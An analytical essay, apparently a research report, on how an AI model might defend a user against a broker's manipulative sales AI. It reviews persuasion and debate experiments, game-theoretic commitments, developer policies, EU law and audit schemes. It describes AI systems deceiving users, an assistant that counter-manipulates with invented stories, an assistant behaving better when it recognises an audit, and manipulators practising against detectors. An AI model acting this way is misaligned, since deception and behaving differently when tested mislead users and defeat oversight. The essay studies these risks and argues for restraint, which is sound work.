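However, the conditions were unusually good for the corrector. It had the whole transcript and the deceiver's secret instructions, it responded within minutes, and the deceiver could not reply. The user's assistant would seldom see the instructions the broker gave its AI, and the broker's AI could message her again the next morning with an answer to every point.

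People who were deceived and then corrected also ended up more inclined to believe the theory than people who heard only an honest case against it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 5.8 points from its starting level in the corrected group and by 12.1 points in the other. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. The deception may therefore have had some lasting effect. The correcting AI had instructions to rebut false claims, so it may have left true but misleading ones unchallenged.

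### Telling the user what the assistant wants

Open defence also requires the assistant to admit that it is trying to change the user's mind. This could make the user resist, but the available evidence suggests that the effect is modest. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, most of them strongly. An AI argued against the theory, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table gives the results of their first study, which had 1,290 participants.

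| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| Participant told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 points |
| Presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the ban on facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The other conditions may have had smaller effects that went undetected. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the original effect. For disclosure of the AI's aim, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2.5. They make it very likely that an assistant that discloses its aim keeps at least half its influence.

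When banned from using facts and arguments, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking participants to think about the victims of the 9/11 attacks. These techniques aren't necessarily manipulative, but a manipulative assistant would use similar ones, and here they achieved about a third of the original effect. In individual conversations, larger falls in belief were associated with facts and cited sources, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. An assistant that replaced evidence with emotion would probably lose influence. The study did not test whether an assistant would gain influence by adding scare tactics to good evidence.

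A single message also had most of the effect of a long conversation. In the second study, with 903 participants, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the participant's beliefs lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4. In the fund case, one clear message about fees might achieve most of what a full dialogue would, which would help a user who has no patience for a second conversation.

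### Why conspiracy theories are a favourable test

Popular conspiracy theories are mostly false, and there is plenty of public evidence against them. An AI that has learned this evidence can answer almost any reason a believer gives. The assistant in the fund case is in a similar position when it argues about fees, but in many disputes it would have less evidence to use.

Some disagreements are about values. Whether the user should accept a greater chance of loss for higher expected growth depends on what she wants from the money, and no document can settle that. Facts can still influence people in such disputes. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections became much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. But if both AIs have accurate facts and the user is deciding how much each fact should matter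 to her, the assistant cannot win simply by being more truthful than the broker's AI.

In a purchase, the timing of a rebuttal matters as well as whether the user believes it. The manipulation succeeds if she believes the false deadline until she signs, and even a perfect rebuttal the next day may be useless if she cannot cancel. The conspiracy experiments did not test this, because participants had nothing to sign or pay for. The assistant may also be unable to find some of the relevant facts, such as the broker's commission, because they are private.

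Relationships are probably the hardest case. Suppose a companion chatbot has convinced a lonely user that her friends secretly resent her. The evidence is in years of conversations that her assistant has never seen. She may also accept every fact the assistant offers and still keep talking to the chatbot because she is fond of it. Rapport seemed to add nothing in *Just the Facts*, but Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so the importance of rapport may depend on the topic.

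### When opposing advocates inform the listener

An assistant that answers the broker's AI gives the user two advocates instead of one. Economists have asked when such competition brings out the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models advocates who try to influence a decision by providing information that the listener can verify, so they can withhold facts but not fabricate them.

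Under this assumption, a clever user may not need a second advocate. Suppose a fund charges 0.2%, 0.8% or 1.5%, and its seller can either prove the fee or say nothing. A seller who charges 0.2% will prove it. The user will then take silence as a sign of a fee of 0.8% or 1.5%, so a seller who charges 0.8% does better to prove that too. Only a seller who charges 1.5% stays silent, so the user can infer that fee from silence.

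Most users do not reason like this, and many would not know there was a fee to ask about. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve the problem for such listeners, but that it can when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the listener then needs less prior knowledge and less suspicion. The broker's AI has an incentive to hide the 1.5% fee and the assistant has an incentive to reveal it, so the user learns about it without having to infer anything from silence. But if the assistant's provider earns a referral fee on a third fund that charges 0.4%, neither advocate gains by mentioning the fund that charges 0.2%.

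Silence also reveals less when the user cannot tell what the seller knows, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains. Suppose half of all funds are good, and a seller's research is inconclusive one time in five. Sellers with good results publish them, while those with bad or inconclusive results say nothing. The chance that a silent seller's fund is good is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, whereas it would be zero if research were always conclusive. Sellers who know their funds are bad can therefore pass for sellers who don't know. An assistant can expose some of them by pointing out what a seller must know, such as its own fees.

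Other models let advocates decide what to investigate. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), the advocates start out knowing no more than the listener. Each publicly chooses an investigation, sees the result privately and then sends a verifiable message about it. More competition between them tends to reveal more information.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches a stronger conclusion, that when advocates have exactly opposite interests, full disclosure is always an equilibrium and usually the only one. Each advocate can always reveal everything, and whatever one gains the other loses, so neither can do better in equilibrium than under full disclosure. If something remained hidden, one of them could typically gain by revealing more. The result depends on the set-up, since the paper also cites research in which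 competition reduces disclosure.

In a laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two senders together revealed more than one sender did alone, and the receiver earned more. The two senders still fell short of the full disclosure that the theory had predicted.

The main problem with applying these results to the fund case is that they limit lying. The broker's AI can say that the offer closes tonight whether or not it does. In some models where opposed and fully informed advocates can lie at some loss to themselves, the listener learns only part of the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica's advocates also start equally ignorant, whereas the broker already knows its commission. And listeners in these later models draw correct conclusions from what they hear, which manipulation is meant to prevent.

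An assistant that checks claims can bring the user's situation closer to the one in the theory. Once it has checked the fund's documents for a deadline, the broker's AI gains little by inventing one. But the assistant can't check a claim that the fund's manager has a special feel for the market. The theory therefore supports open defence mainly where the assistant can check what matters and the user will look at the result.

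### Experiments with AI debate

AI debate is the closest experimental counterpart to this theory. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

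*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. By contrast, single persuaders made less accurate claims when researchers trained them to persuade. Having an opponent may explain the difference, because a debater's claims have to survive rebuttal to win. But another 2024 study found that when debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

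An opponent can also supply evidence that a single adviser leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier consultancy experiments, many of the human judges' errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19. In 896 sessions, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from one or two GPT-4o advisers. They could question the advisers, which had relevant sources to cite. The table separates the single advisers that were right from those that were wrong, a split worked out from the paper's detailed results.

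| AI advisers | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| One, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two, arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

When an adviser argued for a wrong answer and nobody countered it, about half of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up. Adding a second adviser that argued for the right answer raised accuracy from 37% to 70%, which closed about 70% of the gap between having only the wrong adviser and having only the right one. If this carried over to the fund case, an honest assistant would undo most but not all of the broker's influence.

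Debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also put people under less pressure than a sales chat, because the adviser on the wrong side had to argue from cited sources. It could select evidence and mislead with true statements, but it was not instructed to invent a deadline or play on anyone's worries.

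Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". In their five experiments with people, 507 participants each judged one question. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser that was right half the time left it roughly unchanged. Accuracy started low because the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs. The 57.6% reached with debate is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve.

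Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weak. Whether the benefit carries over matters for epistemic autonomy, since a user who has understood an argument about one fund's fees should be able to apply it to another fund.

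Language models did not benefit as reliably from reading the debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. This is a problem for an assistant that reads the broker's case for the user and gives her only a verdict, because the broker's AI may persuade the assistant. Showing her both sides would let her judge for herself, but she would have more to read.

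### A manipulative and a truthful AI at the same time

No experiment found so far has a manipulative AI and a truthful AI freely trying to persuade the same person at the same time. The large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues used one persuader per conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues put the truthful AI after the deceptive one, and the debate experiments required both sides to argue from evidence or coherent reasoning. The monitoring experiments come closer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues placed a monitor beside a manipulative chatbot while people chose a hotel, but the monitor did not argue for the better hotel.

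Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truthful AI systems may have an advantage over deceptive ones because of what people are willing to repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. When an AI had argued against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When an AI had instructions to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points.

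People may have been more careful about what they would post than about what they believed, perhaps because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. That caution would slow the spread of a lie, but it would do little to protect the user in the fund case, who chooses in private and doesn't have to defend her choice to anyone.

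## Commitments to refrain from counter-manipulation and how they could be enforced

If truthful argument works nearly as well as lying, a developer gives up little by building an assistant that uses only open methods to defend its user. But the developer could change that policy after a bad quarter, and neither users nor brokers would notice. A commitment gives the developer a stronger reason to keep the policy, such as a penalty for breaking it or a published rule that outsiders can check.

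### Four kinds of commitment

| Commitment | What it means in the fund case | Who has to believe it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | The assistant never manipulates, whatever the broker's AI does | The user and honest brokers | How far the user can trust her assistant, and whether honest brokers need to fear it |
| Conditional | The assistant holds back only while the broker's AI does | The broker | What the broker expects to lose by manipulating |
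| Mutual | The assistant's provider and the broker both promise restraint | Each party, about the other | Whether either has a reason to strike first |
| Imposed | A law or a platform forbids both sides to manipulate | Every firm under the rule, about its enforcement | What manipulation pays, even for firms that would never have volunteered |

A conditional commitment is hard to make credible. The broker has to believe that the assistant will hold back if the broker's AI does not manipulate the user, and that it will notice and respond if the AI does. If the threatened response is counter-manipulation, the user has to accept an assistant that may one day manipulate her.

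A commitment imposed by an authority needs the least trust between the parties, because the broker only has to expect the authority to punish either side for breaking it. But the authority may have its own interests, as Google did when it removed AdNauseam from its store.

### When mutual restraint lasts

In the one-round game, both sides manipulate and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. If only one side manipulates, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose the two sides play repeatedly, and once either detects a breach, both manipulate in every later round.

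Let *d* be the weight a party places on the next round compared with the current one, and *q* the chance that the other side detects a breach. A breach gains 2 immediately, because the party gets 5 instead of 3. If the other side detects it, the party gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. All the later rounds together have a weight of *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore pays if

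2*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If the other side detects every breach, *d* must be at least 0.5, and if it detects only a quarter of them, *d* must be at least 0.8. When *d* reflects only the chance of meeting again, 0.8 means the parties meet five times on average.

Few people buy funds that often from one broker. But the assistant's provider may serve thousands of the broker's clients, and it can pool what their assistants see. Suppose the provider detects manipulation in 2% of manipulative conversations. A broker that considers each client separately refrains from manipulation only if *d* is at least 0.98. If the broker's AI manipulates 50 of the provider's users in each round, the provider has a 64% chance of detecting at least one case. The required *d* then falls to 0.61, if the provider responds on behalf of all 50.

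The provider could respond by advising its users to take their money elsewhere instead of manipulating the broker in return. The broker would then get 0 in each later round rather than 1, so it would lose 3 a round and the condition would become *d* ≥ 2/(2 + 3*q*). The threshold is 0.4 with certain detection and 0.73 when *q* is 0.25, so leaving deters better than retaliating. Leaving is also better for a user whose assistant counts the harm it does to her, since that assistant gets 0 instead of the −1.5 it got from mutual manipulation. An assistant that has promised never to manipulate can therefore still punish a manipulative broker, as long as its users have other brokers to go to and are willing to leave.

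### False accusations and sellers who never return

The condition above assumes that nobody is ever wrongly accused. Let *f* be the chance that a false accusation ends the restraint in a round when both sides have behaved, and let *q* be the chance that it ends after a breach. The condition becomes

*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*).

If *q* is 0.25 and *f* is 0.05, *d* has to be at least 0.87 instead of 0.8. If *f* reaches half of *q*, no party is patient enough to hold back, because good behaviour no longer protects it well enough from punishment. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, monitors sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulators as about honest agents. A monitor whose ratio of warnings was only slightly above two would be a poor trigger for permanent punishment.

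Pooling conversations improves detection but also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 50 honest conversations has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of rounds will have at least one. The provider would therefore have to wait for several alarms before acting.

Even when restraint is worthwhile, permanent punishment eventually ends it, because a false accusation can trigger the punishment. If false accusations occur in 5% of rounds, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average and never returns. Punishment for a fixed number of rounds allows restraint to resume. If *d* is 0.9, *q* is 0.25 and *f* is 0.05, 13 rounds of punishment are enough to deter a breach, and the parties restrain themselves in about 60% of rounds over the long run. However, a party that wants to break the agreement can make a false accusation as an excuse. Signed transcripts would help, because neither side could then invent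 what the other's system had written.

A manipulator that appears only once has nothing to lose in later rounds. Its *d* is zero, while the threshold is at least 0.4 even with perfect detection. The same is true of a fraudulent broker that changes its name after each victim, because nobody can connect the new name with the old record. Assistants could distrust every unknown seller until it had built up a good record, but that would penalize honest newcomers. Restraint among established firms therefore does not protect users from the people most likely to defraud them.

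### Reasons to hold back without a promise in return

Some benefits of restraint do not depend on what any manipulator does. If the assistant never invents stories, the user can believe it when it reports that a broker is under investigation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, makes a similar argument for honesty. Anthropic writes that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people, so a lie that seems right on one occasion can damage trust in Claude afterwards. The repeated game is with users, so the argument holds even if the assistant meets each manipulator only once.

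Anthropic also wants Claude to think of its answers as policies, by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. This makes it harder to defend counter-manipulation as one small scare from a friendly system, because the developer would be choosing to scare every user whose conversation looked similar, including those talking to an honest broker.

Honest brokers benefit too, because they can tell open defence from attack and need not prepare for rumours about criminal investigations.

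A flat ban on manipulation is also easier for a regulator to enforce. If the law allowed manipulation in reply to manipulation, every broker accused of inventing a deadline could answer that the client's assistant had started it, and the regulator would have to work out who did. Under the ban, a transcript containing the false deadline would be enough to prove a violation. Anthropic says that clear rules generally make violations easier to identify, and that rules make most sense where errors are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the system. But it generally prefers judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations their makers did not foresee.

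### Whether known restraint invites exploitation

An assistant that renounces manipulation can still defend its user openly. One objection to such a commitment is that a broker will push harder once it knows the assistant will never manipulate it in return. This would be right if the assistant did nothing at all, but because it can still defend the user, the objection depends on what counter-manipulation would add to open defense.

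Suppose the prize is again 100 and each unit of manipulation costs 1. The assistant already defends the user openly, with the force of 25 units of manipulation, and has another 25 units of effort available. The table compares ways to use that extra effort. The ratio of 1.2 comes from the experiments in which GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories with and without permission to lie.

| Use of the extra effort | Manipulation by the broker's AI | All manipulation the user faces | Assistant's chance |
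|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% |
| Open defence, if manipulation is twice as persuasive | 23.7 | 23.7 | 61% |
| Open defence, if manipulation is 1.2 times as persuasive | 21.9 | 21.9 | 68% |
| Counter-manipulation | 20.7 | 45.7 | 71% |

The objection is correct in this example, but the added loss is small. Giving up counter-manipulation raises the broker's chance of winning by 3 percentage points if the ratio is 1.2 and by nearly 10 if it is 2. With £6,800 at risk, this adds about £200 or £650 to the user's expected loss. In return, she faces about half as much manipulation. Brokers would have little reason to seek out clients with restrained assistants, since at the lower ratio they would win 32% of the time against these clients and 29% of the time against clients whose assistants manipulate. People with no assistant would remain much easier targets. Restraint would add more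 to the user's expected loss where the assistant cannot check the relevant facts, because its open arguments would then be weaker.

Deterrence also requires publicity, and manipulation of the user rarely works once the user knows about it. The assistant's scare stories can deter a broker only if the broker knows about them. If the provider announces that its assistant tells such stories, users can read the announcement too and will discount the stories. If the provider keeps the practice secret, the stories may work, but they deter only brokers that have already lost sales to them. Threats to leave, complain to a regulator or warn other clients do not have this problem, because they work just as well when the user knows about them.

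A user can know that their assistant is deceiving the broker's AI without spoiling the deception, so the objection is stronger against a promise never to deceive opposing systems. But a broker that knows some clients' claims are false can demand proof, which removes much of the threat.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic's constitution comes closest to a unilateral commitment. It limits Claude to legitimate ways of changing people's beliefs, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis (paltering). Neither rule has an exception for manipulation that benefits the user. The constitution also lists protections that companies building on Claude cannot remove, but these forbid psychological manipulation of users only when it is "against their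 own interests".

A user's consent could permit deception. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. Claude can also lie to someone who has asked it to without breaking its honesty rules. A user who told Claude to make up whatever would keep her out of expensive funds might therefore have waived her protection against deception. Anthropic defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and that definition does not mention consent.

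The constitution also covers much of what Claude might do to an opposing system. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including the other party in a negotiation. Anthropic wants it to apply the same core values when dealing with other AI systems, while allowing for relevant differences between AIs and people. Claude may treat a hostile agent with suspicion, but this does not permit Claude to deceive it. Telling the broker's AI about an imaginary offer from a rival therefore seems to break the rules. If the user asks Claude to draft the same bluff for her to send, the honesty rules do not apply, because they cover only Claude's own assertions. Claude would instead decide whether to help based on Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm.

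When a broker builds its sales AI on Claude, the constitution restrains that AI too. By default, Claude must not create false urgency, whatever the broker's instructions say. If both sides use Claude, their common supplier has imposed something like a mutual commitment on them.

But honesty is not one of Anthropic's hard constraints, the short list of things Claude must never do under any instructions, although Anthropic says it should work much like one. The document covers the company's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also admits that training may not produce the behaviour the document describes. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to.

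Anthropic's usage policy restricts customers rather than the model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, a version that takes effect on 12 November 2026 forbids customers to use Claude to run fake accounts, fabricate news websites, conceal where messages come from, or build infrastructure for political or commercial influence operations. A provider whose Claude-based assistant posted fake reviews of a broker would probably break this policy, even if it did so to protect users.

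One red line in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that the company will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It makes no exception for manipulation that benefits the user, though one could argue that a single improvised scare tactic is neither targeted nor scaled. Because the red line concerns human autonomy, it does not clearly protect an opposing AI system from deception. It also appears in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, ahead of the direct instructions to the model, so it is more a promise about what the company will permit than a rule for the model to apply in conversation.

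OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, these include honesty and transparency, and human agency, and models are supposed to help users make their own decisions. Frightening a user for her own good is hard to reconcile with that aim. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

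Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, sets thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than rules for its behaviour. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models able to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Reaching the threshold is supposed to prompt further safety measures. An assistant that frightens one user out of a bad investment is far below it, and it does not cover deceiving other AI systems.

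### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. A breach requires several things together:

- an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- they materially distort someone's behaviour, by design or in effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken
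- this causes significant harm to her or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If the fund case took place in the EU, the assistant's invented investigation would meet all the conditions except perhaps harm. The user gains money, so a court would have to find that someone else was harmed. One lost sale would hardly count, but a rumour that thousands of assistants spread about an honest firm might. Lying to the broker's AI is mostly outside the provision, which protects people's decisions, not software's. The provision could apply if the lie then misled the broker's staff and significantly harmed them or others.

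The harm condition also helps the original manipulator, who can argue that a higher yearly fee is not significant harm. EU consumer law is stricter about false deadlines. It bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, whether or not anyone can prove harm. Such a rule is closer to a flat ban, which would be easy for a regulator to enforce.

### The People's Pledge

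The "People's Pledge" is a rare example of a promise of mutual restraint between rivals that had both a penalty and a measured result. Scott Brown, the Republican senator for Massachusetts, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, signed it in January 2012 to keep outside groups from advertising in their race. They could not order the groups to stop, so they agreed to penalise themselves. If an outside group paid for a television, radio or online advertisement that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign would give half the advertisement's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Brown's campaign paid after the American Petroleum Institute ran advertisements in his favour.

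Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, later compared the Massachusetts race with closely fought Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside groups accounted for about 9% of spending in Massachusetts and roughly half to two-thirds in the other states. The pledge probably caused much of this difference, since outside spending to help a candidate would have cost that candidate money. But the comparison covers only four states, and Brown and Warren both raised exceptional sums themselves, which reduced the outside groups' share. Groups could also still spend money on mailed leaflets and door-to-door canvassing, which the pledge didn't cover.

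The pledge limited who paid for advertisements but did not address whether they were misleading, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulation. Its design is still instructive because everyone could see or hear a breach, the penalty was easy to calculate, and neither side had to retaliate with advertisements of its own. In a private sales chat, only the user and the two AI systems could see a breach.

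A voluntary pledge also requires both sides to want it. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, his opponent Jeanne Shaheen proposed the same pledge and he declined. A broker that profits from manipulation would presumably decline too, unless its clients or a regulator penalized it for refusing.

### Deposits, liability and audits

Christiano suggested to Wei Dai that senders put down deposits or accept legal liability, by analogy with physical machines. When he deals with a machine, he wants somebody to be liable for what it does and enough monitoring to show who caused any harm. Today the state mostly provides this. The same arrangement for messages would make manipulation expensive to attempt, even if a defender notices it only afterwards or only occasionally.

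The deposit has to be large enough to make up for the attempts that go unnoticed. Suppose that manipulating a client earns the broker £200 on average and that an independent arbiter catches one case in ten. A deposit above £2,000 then makes manipulation unprofitable. If the arbiter also wrongly penalises honest brokers in 1% of conversations, manipulating raises the risk of losing the deposit by only 9 percentage points, so the deposit has to exceed about £2,200. An honest broker would then lose about £22 per conversation on average to the arbiter's mistakes.

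If the arbiter catches only 2% of manipulative conversations and wrongly penalises 1% of honest ones, the deposit has to exceed £20,000. An honest broker would then lose an average of £200 per conversation, as much as manipulation earns. Improving the arbiter's accuracy therefore helps more than raising the deposit. The warrants that Lei and colleagues tested were cheap because buyers could check a product's quality for $1. Deciding whether a conversation was manipulative is much harder.

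A deposit can restrain a one-time manipulator because the money is set aside before the conversation starts. Liability ties up no money in advance, but it works only if the victim can find the firm and the firm can pay. A small broker with 100 conversations open at once would have £220,000 tied up in deposits of £2,200 each. Insurance could replace much of that, and insurers would then have a reason to inspect the broker's AI.

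An assistant's provider could back a promise not to counter-manipulate by putting up a bond, which it would lose if an auditor caught the assistant manipulating anyone. The auditor would stage conversations in which a broker's AI manipulates a pretend user and see how the assistant responds. If the assistant counter-manipulates in 1% of such conversations, 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The tests have to look like real conversations, since an assistant that recognised them might behave better than usual. The auditor also has to be sure that users get the version it tested.

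### Claims that other agents can check

Restraint is easier to enforce if agents can verify what they tell each other. A signature shows who made a claim, but Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Standing, Not Truth* that signatures did little to stop agents acting on false ones. In each of 72 tests, an AI agent chose software packages from a catalogue in which one publisher's description included a false claim about a competing package, such as that its developers had stopped work on it. The claim changed the agent's choice in all 72 tests, and still did so in 69 when it carried a valid signature, which agents often cited as a reason to believe it. Marking every description as its publisher's own statement did not help either. The agent repeated who had made the claim and then reasoned as if it were true.

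Louck and colleagues therefore check whether the speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make the claim. Publishers have standing to describe their own packages but not to declare a rival's abandoned. Software can check standing by looking up who owns the package, without determining whether the claim is true. When used to decide which descriptions to act on, the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. Across 13 other agents, removing the offending sentence reduced the false claims' success rate from 50.7% of decisions to 10.3%.

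In the fund case, such a check would stop the broker's AI from claiming that the cheaper fund is about to close. The assistant, in turn, has no standing to tell the broker's AI that a rival has offered a lower fee, so it would have to present the rival's own signed offer. This makes the bluff hard without anyone having to judge the assistant's motives. The false deadline would still pass the check because the broker is entitled to describe its own offer, so a deposit suits that kind of claim better.

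The same rule would block honest warnings if it were applied too widely. For example, it would stop an assistant from telling its user about the broker's 1.5% fee, because that is a claim about somebody else's product. The user would have to exempt her own assistant, or accept such claims when they come with a link to the fund's documents.

### Programs that read each other's rules

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that restraint can be stable even in a single round if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that refrains from manipulation if the other program is identical and manipulates otherwise. Both then refrain and get 3. A player that submits anything else is manipulated and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This could work between strangers who will never meet again.

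If the arrangement requires identical programs, two developers who both want restraint but write their own code would end up manipulating each other over any small difference in the code. Later researchers found versions that let differently written programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do. With a small probability, it instead cooperates without simulating, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

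Language models are much harder to read than these programs. Even with all of an assistant's model weights, a broker might be unable to prove that the assistant will never manipulate. The two sides could more easily exchange their systems' written instructions and use secure hardware to certify that those instructions are in use. Even then, a model may manipulate without being told to, as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

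Openness can also weaken the assistant's defences, because a manipulator that can read everything the assistant looks for can practise avoiding it. The provider could publish the rule against manipulation and keep the details of its detectors private, since brokers need to know only how the assistant will treat them. The broker has more to hide, because its instructions may include the commission and the order to push the expensive fund. An assistant could treat a refusal to show them as grounds for suspicion, much as a buyer infers that a fee is high when the seller won't disclose it, but an honest broker might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.
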